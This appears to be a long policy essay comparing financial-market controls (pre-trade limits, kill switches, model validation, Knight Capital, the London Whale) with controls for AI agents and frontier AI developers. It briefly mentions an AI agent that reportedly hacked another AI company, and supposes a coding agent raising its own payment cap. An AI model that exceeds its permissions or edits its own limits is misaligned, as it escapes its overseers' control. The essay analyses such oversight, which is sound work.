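The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its system must reject any order that would exceed either limit. If a customer with a $10 million limit has already placed orders worth $9.8 million, the system rejects a further order for $300,000. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is unusual or they duplicate an earlier order. A bid of $190 for a share that trades at $19 is probably a typing error. Other checks enforce trading rules,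 for instance by blocking orders for shares that the customer may not trade.

Each broker, not the SEC, chooses the numerical limits and must be able to defend them as reasonable. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of the checks so that customers can't loosen them. It must also review the arrangement every year, and its chief executive must certify that the arrangement complies with the rule.

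RTS 6, the European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, has applied since January 2018. It is more detailed than the American rule and covers an algorithm from its first test to its yearly review. The last column of this table gives a possible equivalent of each control for the claims agent.

| Control | What RTS 6 requires of a trading firm | An equivalent for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
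| Testing | Test away from live markets before first use and before any substantial update | Run old claims through a copy of the payment system |
| Staged release | Launch with preset limits on orders, positions, instruments and trading venues | Start with small claims in one region |
| Limits before each order | Block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages | Cap each payment, the daily total and emails per hour |
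| Repeat limit | Switch the system off after a preset number of repeated trades, until a designated person restarts it | Stop after a third payment on the same claim |
| Real-time monitoring | Produce alerts within five seconds of a problem | Alert staff when payments run far ahead of normal |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately | Cut off access to payments and email |
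| Yearly self-assessment | Have risk staff write a report, internal audit check it and senior managers approve it | Do the same |

Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest traffic of the past six months. If a limit blocks an order the firm still wants to send, a designated person can authorise it, but only for that trade, in exceptional circumstances and after the risk function has checked the order.

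Few of these controls depend on whether the algorithm predicts the market correctly. A firm can keep using a strategy that loses money if its orders stay within the limits and don't disrupt the market. Both sets of rules are binding and apply whatever technology produces the order. Share orders from a language model at an American broker have to pass the same checks as orders from a simple program, although the model risk guidance for banks excludes generative AI.

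### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital Americas handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC described the incident in an October 2013 order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The error occurred in a router called SMARS, which took in large orders and sent them to the market in smaller pieces. SMARS had an old feature called Power Peg, which used a running count of the shares traded to stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

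In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. It began installing the code in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of SMARS's eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

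From about 8 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading shares for orders it had already filled. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, and Power Peg began running there too.

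By the end, SMARS had turned 212 retail orders into millions of orders to the market. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, according to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News. Outside investors rescued the firm within days. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

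An automatic position limit would have stopped Knight's trading almost at once. Knight put trades that it could not match to a customer's order into an account with a $2 million limit, but had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading in roughly the first second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million if those positions had lost value at the same rate as Knight's actual positions.

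The other controls would have been less reliable. Testing the new code would not have revealed the fault, because the new code worked. Knight released it in stages, but the problem was on the server that never received it. A second technician might well have noticed the missing copy. A kill function would have helped only if somebody had decided to use it, and Knight had no adequate procedures to guide staff in such an emergency. If staff had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would still have lost about $50 million, assuming the positions grew steadily.

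Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the router then multiplied them, and no control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A limit is most useful at the last point before an action takes effect, because a fault can arise at any earlier point. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note on the SEC's order, advised brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves aberrantly. The 97 emails could not halt the system because they depended on somebody reading them.

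Warnings have the same weakness even when they appear in front of the person responsible. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The rest of the order then went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024 and noted that it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

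### What a limit costs and what it misses

A hard block also stops legitimate work. Suppose the claims agent makes 150 payments on an ordinary day, averaging $1,600 and totaling $240,000. The $500,000 cap is about twice that. If claims triple after a storm, the day's payments should total $720,000, but the agent stops at $500,000, and almost a third of the customers have to wait when they most need the money.

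The insurer could let a designated manager raise the cap for the day, as a trading firm can for a blocked order. This works if storms are rare, but a manager who gets the same request every windy week will soon approve it without looking, and may do so when a fault is causing the extra payments. The insurer could instead set a permanent cap of $2 million, which would avoid most interruptions but let a fault on a quiet day cost four times as much.

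A cap will not catch losses that build up slowly. If the agent wrongly pays out $20,000 a day, it stays far below the limit but costs the insurer $5 million over 250 working days. Staff would find this only by reviewing claims, so the insurer still needs outcomes analysis.

Limits on individual agents can also add up to more than the firm intended. Fifty agents with a daily cap of $500,000 each can pay out $25 million a day. An agent that may not pay more than $5,000 at once could make four payments of $4,000, whether or not it was trying to avoid the limit. The SEC dealt with both problems by requiring brokers to set aggregate thresholds as well as limits on single orders. The insurer can likewise cap the total paid on each claim and the total paid by all its agents.

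### The OCC's framework for examiners

American bank regulators have no equivalent of the market access rule for AI agents. The closest is the framework for examiners that the OCC issued on November 4, 2026. Its main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase" in intensity with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Uses with more serious potential consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failures.

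The language is permissive because the framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The agency intends to update the framework regularly. (The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.)

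Lawyers are nevertheless advising banks to prepare for examiners' questions. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli recommended documenting what AI tools may do, what customer data they can reach and who can shut them down, especially for agents that can change account records or execute transactions.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars, with two components appearing under two pillars each. The last column of this table applies the pillars to an invented bank agent that handles disputed card payments and can refund up to $500. The example questions in that column do not come from the OCC.

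| Pillar | Components | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which accounts can it credit? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Can the bank recover a mistaken refund? |
| Control | Cybersecurity; data governance; compliance; privacy; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | Could a customer's message change its instructions? |
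| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive sees its error rate? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | If staff stop it, who handles today's disputes? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can an auditor reconstruct a refund from the logs? |

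A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene in practice. Morrison Foerster lists volume of work among the factors that may determine which is suitable. Staff can approve 20 refunds a day individually. At 20,000 a day, they can only watch the totals and stop the agent if something looks wrong, so the limits on each refund matter much more.

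The resilience question matters because stopping a system does not undo what it has done. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after SMARS stopped. The refund agent might have told 300 customers that their money was on its way, and somebody would have to find those customers and decide what to pay them.

The framework gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers, based on their consequences, how much agency they give the system and how much human oversight they have. Morrison Foerster's summary adds more specific factors, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how broad the system's permissions are. The tiers don't depend on technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can move money may belong in a higher tier than an advanced drafting tool.

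The refund agent shows why this is sensible. Suppose it is a 20-line program, with no machine learning, that refunds any disputed charge under $500 if the customer has made no other claim in the past year. Fraudsters discover that the program looks up past claims by card number, so a replacement card gives them a clean record. Over one weekend they collect 6,000 refunds of $400, or $2.4 million. That same weekend, the bank's most advanced language model drafts an internal report with a made-up figure, and the employee who asked for the draft deletes the figure.

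Neither system falls under the current American guidance on model risk, because the refund program follows fixed rules without any statistical theory and the language model is generative AI. The OCC's framework at least gives examiners a reason to look at the refund program first. A daily cap of $100,000 on refunds would have limited the weekend's loss to $200,000 without the bank needing to know about the flaw.

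The framework's main weakness is that it is hard to enforce. Under the rule in effect since November 2, an examiner who finds that nobody can stop the refund agent can require the bank to fix the problem only if the bank has broken a banking law or the examiner could reasonably expect material financial harm. The SEC, by contrast, can penalise a broker for inadequate controls even if no loss follows. Bank supervisors could take the same approach to agents that move money by requiring a hard limit and a tested way to stop the system, while letting each bank set its own limit. The OCC is cautious because the technology is changing quickly. That is a good reason not to prescribe a validation method, but a payment cap works the same way whatever technology the agent uses.

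### Hong Kong, Singapore and FINRA

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, published a paper on agentic AI in November 2026. Lai (2026) reported in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the paper, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. The HKMA had been more cautious in August 2024, when it told banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stage of using generative AI with customers. A small bank may find it easier to limit what an agent can do than to handle other parts of governance. It may not have anyone who can validate a language model, but it already knows how to cap payments and revoke a user's access.

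Singapore's financial industry has designed a check that resembles the one on share orders. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. Under SAFR, a series of checkpoints verifies and records an agent's proposed action before it takes place (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). The white paper includes case studies involving Ant Financial, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, and firms have applied the framework to client engagement, payments and treasury work. These cases suggest that the checks are practical, but they are poor evidence of how often a harmful action would get through, because the industry developed the framework and supplied the cases.

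In November 2026, former MAS head Ravi Menon compared AI agents with human fund managers. He said a family that hires an outside manager does not approve every trade, and asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). The comparison works well for the numerical parts of a manager's mandate. If a family forbids investing more than 5 percent of its money in one company, software can enforce that rule before every trade. But a human manager also has a licence and a career to lose, which discourages bad conduct that the mandate does not mention. An agent has neither, so it may need tighter boundaries than a person with the same job.

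FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It also warned that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. FINRA suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can access, decide when a person must approve its actions, record what it does and restrict what it can do. Brokers don't have to follow these suggestions, but they still have a binding duty to supervise their business.

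FINRA has a rule for trading algorithms that would be difficult to extend to AI agents. Since 2017, people at a broker who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm have had to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. For an agent built on a rented language model, the broker could register the employee who writes the prompt and sets the limits. The supplier's engineers have at least as much influence over how the agent behaves, but they would not have to register because they don't work for the broker.

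Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that commented on the Financial Stability Board's report on AI, listed its controls for agents: an identifier for each agent, prohibited actions, approval checkpoints, two authorisations for financial transactions, audit trails and kill switches. Two authorisations help most when they are independent. If one copy of a language model proposes a payment and another approves it, the second can repeat the first's misreading.

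### Agents that act for customers

A bank can restrict its own agents, but customers are starting to use agents too. If a customer gives an agent her password, the bank cannot tell whether she or the software is making a payment. In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to share their login details with agents (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Chia said a bank cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is staying within her instructions.

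MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol that would give banks information about an AI agent's identity, authority, mandate, origins and reliability, and about the person it represents. A bank could then decide what to let the agent do and provide a separate secure channel for it. MAS will also set up a sandbox, or controlled trial, in which agents make payments and manage companies' cash. In the cash management trial, companies would set their agents' mandates, and the banks would set controls and decide the terms on which they accept each instruction.

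Suppose a small company authorises an agent to pay a list of existing suppliers up to $20,000 each until the end of March. On March 10 the agent asks the bank to send $18,000 to a supplier. The bank could use the protocol to confirm that the agent represents the company, that the supplier is on the list, and that the amount and date fall within the mandate, but not to find out whether the invoiced goods ever arrived.

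Chia asked who should be responsible when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, and the protocol alone will not determine that. One possible model is the market access rule, which the SEC applied to a similar problem. Customers' software was sending orders under American brokers' names, and the SEC made the brokers responsible for checking those orders. If banks had the same responsibility for customers' agents, they would have a strong reason to enforce mandates. They might also refuse most agents, especially for customers with small accounts, because one bad payment could cost more than the bank earns from the account. A fairer division would make the bank liable for payments outside the mandate and the customer liable for bad decisions within it, though ordinary consumers would need help writing a mandate that protects them.

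### Emails, contracts and code

Share orders are unusually easy to limit because each has a price and a size, and all of them pass through a system that the broker controls. Payments are nearly as easy to limit, but many of an agent's other actions are harder.

| Action | What a limit can check | Harm that can pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Share order | Price, size, total position | A poor trade of normal size |
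| Payment | Amount, recipient, daily total | A forged invoice for a plausible amount |
| Email | Recipient, attachments, number sent | A false promise |
| Contract | Value, length, other party | A clause accepting unlimited liability |
| Code | Which files change and where the code runs | One wrong line |

The claims agent might send five emails per claim, or 300,000 a year. The insurer can cap the number per hour and allow emails only to the customer on file. Those limits would stop a flood of messages or a leak to a stranger, but they would not stop the agent from wrongly telling a customer that her policy covers a new roof. That statement has no price attached, but it could cost the insurer $40,000 if she relies on it. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds. The tribunal rejected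 the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements.

The insurer can make emails more like trading orders by restricting their form. For example, the agent could choose from 60 approved letters and fill in only names, dates and amounts, which other software checks against the claim file. This suits requests for documents and confirmations of payment. If none of the letters answers a customer's question, the agent would have to pass it to an adjuster, so the insurer loses some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

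The insurer could instead have a second language model read every email before it goes out. If one email in 200 contains a serious error, the agent writes 1,500 such emails a year, and a checker that catches 80 percent of them lets 300 through. The checker may still be worth having, but it is also a model with an error rate, so the insurer has to validate it and no longer has a limit that works regardless of a model's errors.

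Contracts allow a similar compromise. A bank's purchasing agent could negotiate the price and delivery date within set ranges, and use the bank's standard terms for everything else. If the supplier wants to change the liability clause, a lawyer takes over.

Even a payment can cause problems that a limit on its amount won't catch. Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You* gives the example of an agent that moves a bank's funds between departments that define "available" money differently. One counts funds that nobody has a claim on, another counts only funds within a daily limit, and a third counts only settled funds. The agent combines these into its own definition, and the transfer passes every control even though no responsible person has approved that definition. A cap would limit the amount transferred but would not correct a regulatory report that repeats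 the agent's figure, so the bank has to settle what "available" means before it lets the agent use the term.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect. Knight's loss came from one missing copy of the code and one reused marker, and a rule against changing more than 500 lines at a time would not have prevented it. A limit on orders would have contained the damage even if nobody understood the code. A bank that lets an agent write software can likewise limit, for example, how much money the finished program can move, which accounts it can reach and how many customer records it can read in an hour. The bank can also try the program on a small share of customers first and keep the old version ready.

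This protection fails if the agent can change the limits. A coding agent with access to the payment system's settings might raise the $500,000 cap because a task requires a payment of $600,000. The SEC required brokers to control their own checks so that customers could not weaken them. The insurer should likewise keep the cap in a system that the claims agent cannot edit. The kill function should revoke the agent's access to payments and email, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it.

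## How well model risk supervision has worked in finance

Banks and their supervisors have a mixed record of finding model errors, and most controls work only if somebody finds them. A payment cap is an exception, because it works even when the model behind a payment is wrong.

The best evidence concerns the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, and its capital must equal at least 8 percent of the total, called risk-weighted assets. A €10 million loan with a weight of 100 percent needs €800,000 of capital. Since 2007, international rules have let banks set the weights with their own models if a supervisor approves them. If a bank's model gives that loan a weight of 50 percent, the bank needs only €400,000, so it gains from a low weight even if that weight understates the risk.

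### Three tests of banks' own models

Germany's introduction of these rules created something close to an experiment. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied it in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, with data up to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 applied to use their own models, and they moved their loan portfolios to the new system one at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a company could have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's estimate yet determined how much capital it had to hold against its loan.

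Banks' default estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set capital requirements. For a typical borrower, that reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more, for the unsecured part of these loans. The first comparison is more reliable, because a recession that raised defaults everywhere could not explain why two banks' estimates differed for the same company.

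The interest rates suggest that the banks did not believe their own low estimates. A bank that did should have charged less, but these banks charged about as much or more on the loans they rated as safer. This counts against an innocent explanation, which is that the most optimistic bank tends to win the loan. If ten banks make honest but imperfect estimates, the one that most underestimates a company's risk will offer the best terms, and the register will record only its estimate. The gap was also larger at banks with little capital, which had more to gain. Supervisors had approved all of the models, and Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They found no drop in the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio changed systems, and the worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform.

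American evidence comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, so each must estimate the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. In a 2014 version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, they put the difference in estimated default rates at up to one percentage point across a portfolio. According to slides on the same research, the bias could reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets by up to 20 percent.

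The link between low capital and lower risk estimates remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it is probably not just that banks with little capital are worse at modelling. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on loans less well, which suggests that they contained less information. Comparing banks' estimates shows which is lower but not which is correct, so part of the gap could be excessive caution at the banks with more capital.

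Trading models can be tested more directly because they produce daily results. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly results from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. A correct model at the 99 percent level should produce about 0.63 exceptions (days with a loss above the forecast) in a quarter of 63 trading days. The models averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so they were too cautious in calm markets and much too optimistic in the crisis. Despite these errors, the average for the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected number.

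When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the average number. The financial crisis could explain this, because it reduced banks' capital and made their models less accurate at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues looked at banks close to the line between the green zone and the yellow zone, which starts at five exceptions in a year. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Such banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below the line. Differences in model quality probably don't explain so large a gap, since a model that has failed five times should not be much worse than one that has failed four times.

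This exposes a weakness in the Basel penalty for exceptions, which comes months after the bank has saved the capital. Banks that are desperate for capital may accept the later penalty, and supervisors most need to be able to trust those banks' risk estimates.

### The London Whale

By January 2012, SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months and JPMorgan Chase had a department for reviewing models. A London team in the bank's Chief Investment Office was trading credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The team's positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one trader on the team the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter to regulators from Senator Carl Levin, who led an investigation of the trades.

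In mid-2011 a manager asked an analyst for a new value-at-risk model that would produce lower figures. The team had a reasonable argument for the change. Losses should have exceeded the old model's 95 percent forecast on about 12 days a year, but the analyst said they had not done so once in the previous year. This suggested that the old model was too cautious, although a model's performance in a calm year is weak evidence of how it will perform in a bad one.

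For four days in January 2012, the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit and the limit for the whole bank. Instead of reducing the positions, staff rushed the new model through approval, telling colleagues that it would cut the value-at-risk figure by 44 percent. The reviewers approved it with questions still open. On its first day, the model cut the figure by half, which brought it back within the limits.

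The reviewers had noticed that staff calculated the figure by hand in spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone", according to Calleam's summary of the bank's internal report. They approved the model along with a plan to automate the work, but nobody checked whether the automation took place. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) noted that an error in one formula lowered the reported risk. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2 to 3 percent, the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent, instead of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change, an error that a reviewer could have found quickly with a calculator.

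Under the new model, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months without another value-at-risk breach. Other measures did show the danger. At the end of February, a different model estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a bad year, almost exactly what it went on to lose, but a senior risk manager called the result "garbage". Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times. In May the bank went back to the old value-at-risk model, and the reported risk nearly doubled.

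The OCC, JPMorgan's main supervisor, did not notice the change of model when it happened. Its later examination was scathing. The bank was using 40 value-at-risk models that its own reviewers had rejected, and the OCC found that the reviewers lacked the standing to challenge the business. SR 11-7 had rightly called for reviewers with that standing, but publishing the guidance had not given them any power.

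The office's limit also failed because it depended on the model. A $60 billion cap on the portfolio's face value would have been cruder, but changing a formula could not have doubled the room under it.

### What persistent inspectors found

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, took a more forceful approach. Its targeted review of internal models involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. The review produced more than 5,000 findings, and the ECB ordered the banks to correct the problems by set deadlines (ECB 2021). Risk-weighted assets for the investigated models rose by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. At the 8 percent minimum capital ratio, that requires about €22 billion more capital. About a third of the findings were material, according to an ECB newsletter, but the banks could keep using their models, in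 some cases with conditions.

That is an average of more than 25 findings per investigation, in models that banks were already using to set their capital. The review shows that determined inspectors can find many problems, but also that earlier checks had missed them. The €275 billion reflects what the inspectors demanded and does not prove that the models became accurate.

In *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund studied 267 European inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended with the supervisor raising a bank's risk-weighted assets until it fixed a model. The severity of the findings explained the size of the increase, but their number did not. The severe findings mostly concerned how banks handled the data that went into their models. The increases required banks to hold at least €10 billion more capital in total,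 while all of the ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 came to €44.3 million. Unlike a small fine, a higher capital requirement also removes the benefit a bank gets from a model that understates risk.

Later results are somewhat encouraging. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared EU banks' default estimates for small and medium-sized businesses with actual defaults between 2017 and 2024. On average, the estimates were 1.5 times the actual rate. This is only limited reassurance, because the estimates are meant to be long-run averages and should exceed actual defaults in good years. Some banks' estimates were also only about half the actual rate.

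Casellina and colleagues therefore tested each bank's rating grades separately, looking for more defaults than chance would explain. A standard test, which assumes that borrowers default independently, flagged grades containing 16.7 percent of the lending. Once they accounted for borrowers tending to default together and bad years tending to follow bad years, the share fell to about 3 percent. The share has declined in recent years, probably because banks have better data and add larger safety margins. Correcting the flagged estimates would lower the banks' main capital ratio by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

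The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) also reported that banks' default estimates varied less in 2024 than in 2015 for several types of lending. Banks can still all be wrong in the same direction, but closer agreement leaves less room for a bank to pick a convenient number. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inspections, because the rules also changed in those years.

### The cost of SR 11-7

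American banks complained instead that model supervision had become slow and mechanical. SR 11-7 told banks to adapt it to their size and the risk of their models, but banks said that examiners and the banks' own validators treated it as a checklist and asked for the same reviews and documents whether or not a model mattered. This may have happened because validators seldom get into trouble for requesting too many documents but may have to explain any gaps to an examiner.

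Delays from validation can cost more than the paperwork. Suppose criminals find a way to steal $40,000 a day from a bank's customers, and the fraud team writes a fix within a week. If validation takes another 60 days, the customers or the bank lose another $2.4 million. The bank could instead install the fix immediately, limit the number of payments it may block, and validate it afterwards. Banks made a similar argument about machine learning, where a team that expects months of review for each update may keep using an older, worse model.

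The agencies gave way in stages. In 2021 they stressed that banks could apply the principles flexibly to systems for detecting money laundering, and asked for comments on how well the principles suited those systems. In 2025 the OCC sent community banks a notice about yearly validation, and in April 2026 the agencies issued the looser text, citing industry feedback. Most of the evidence for the complaint came from banks, which had an interest in lighter supervision. The complaint may still be true, but that interest is a reason to want figures on how long reviews took and how many errors they caught.

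Critics of the wider loosening think American supervisors have been too slow to act rather than too strict. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to lead its bank supervision, warned in November 2025 that weakening supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before excessive risks build up. Public interest groups had objected similarly to the Federal Reserve's 2021 rule on guidance.

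Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings open against it. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's model showed more exposure to rising interest rates than its limit allowed, the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual exposure. JPMorgan had also changed a model after breaking a risk limit, during the London Whale trades in 2012.

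Both sides can cite those 31 findings. Banks see them as evidence that examiners recorded problems without recognising the one that mattered, and Beyer and Kund's results support focusing on severity. But in Europe the severe problems were often in data handling, where a flaw can look like a paperwork issue until it causes a loss. JPMorgan's manual spreadsheets looked like a paperwork issue in January 2012. Under the current American rule, an examiner who saw them before the losses might have been able to make only a non-binding observation.

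### Losses that never happened

Nobody can calculate how much money SR 11-7 saved. If a validator finds a wrong formula before a model goes into use, the bank corrects it and never records the loss it avoided. The agencies also issued the guidance to all large banks at once, so researchers can't compare them with similar banks that didn't receive it. Failures are also more visible than successes. The Senate investigated the London Whale losses, but if a reviewer had stopped a similar model at another bank, any record of it would have been confidential.

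The record of failures is incomplete too. Beyer and Kund argue that banks under-report losses from faulty models, and that supervisors' data contain far more cases than the public record. A bad model may only reduce a bank's profits for a few years, and the bank can blame the market.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of supervision when it changes for some banks and not others. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2019) studied an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's remote supervision of small banks. The banks' share values fell by 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, because the banks spent more on monitoring themselves and managers kept more of the gains. Supervision apparently benefited even the owners of the supervised banks. The study did not isolate the supervision of models. Agencies could learn more about the effects of future guidance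 by introducing it at different times for different banks, as Germany did with its capital rules.

There is much clearer evidence that firms tend to produce favourable models when they gain from them. This can happen without anyone lying, because a modeller makes many choices that could reasonably go either way, such as how many years of data to use or how to treat an unusual default. If five such choices each lower an estimate by 5 percent, the result is 23 percent lower, about the size of the gap in Germany. A validator who examined the choices one at a time might accept them all.

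The validator would do better to compare the final estimate with actual defaults, or with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from optimistic estimates. The latest Basel rules will eventually prevent a bank's own models from lowering its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. An AI company that has to test its own model before selling it has a similar interest in a good result, but its supervisors have no standard formula to use instead.

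## Internal controls that frontier AI developers can borrow

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The process resembled a bank's model review, in that staff gathered the evidence, colleagues and outsiders criticised it, and the company decided how much risk remained. Frontier developers can use much of what banks have learned about such reviews, but some of those lessons depend on conditions that developers don't meet.

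### Risk tiers and capability thresholds

A bank ranks its models largely by what it uses them for, while frontier developers rank theirs by what the models can do. Developers' published policies on severe risks, called safety frameworks, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer plans stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic training real help in making a biological weapon.

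Ranking models by ability makes sense for a product with millions of users, because the developer can't list every use and has to plan for the worst one. In SR 26-2's terms, this ranking measures inherent risk and assumes high materiality. But a developer can list its own internal uses of a model, which might include drafting a press release and rewriting the code that trains the model's successor, and could put them in different tiers, as a bank would.

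A bank's tiers work if someone other than the model's owner can check the rating and a high rating leads to work the owner can't skip. Checking is hard when the measurement is rough. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI sped it up, as an early warning that models may soon improve themselves with little human help. Its public report said that AI had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below double and a higher figure described as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97 times the earlier pace.

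METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error can't show whether the true value is above or below 2, so the developer in effect chooses the rating.

The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better. But in 2012, JPMorgan's traders got back under a risk limit by replacing the model that measured their risk, so a developer that redefines a threshold should report whether its models would cross the old one.

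Developers' frameworks are weakest on what happens after a model crosses a threshold. In many of them, the company says only that it "may consider" steps such as pausing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies sometimes slow down anyway. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would do so while it overhauled its research and training systems, after one of its agents hacked another AI company. But a bank's top risk tier is useful because the business unit knows beforehand what consequences the rating will have.

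### Independent validation and METR's review

Developers run most of the tests on their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used an arrangement closer to a bank's. Four employees wrote the assessment, two others reviewed it, and METR reviewed it from outside.

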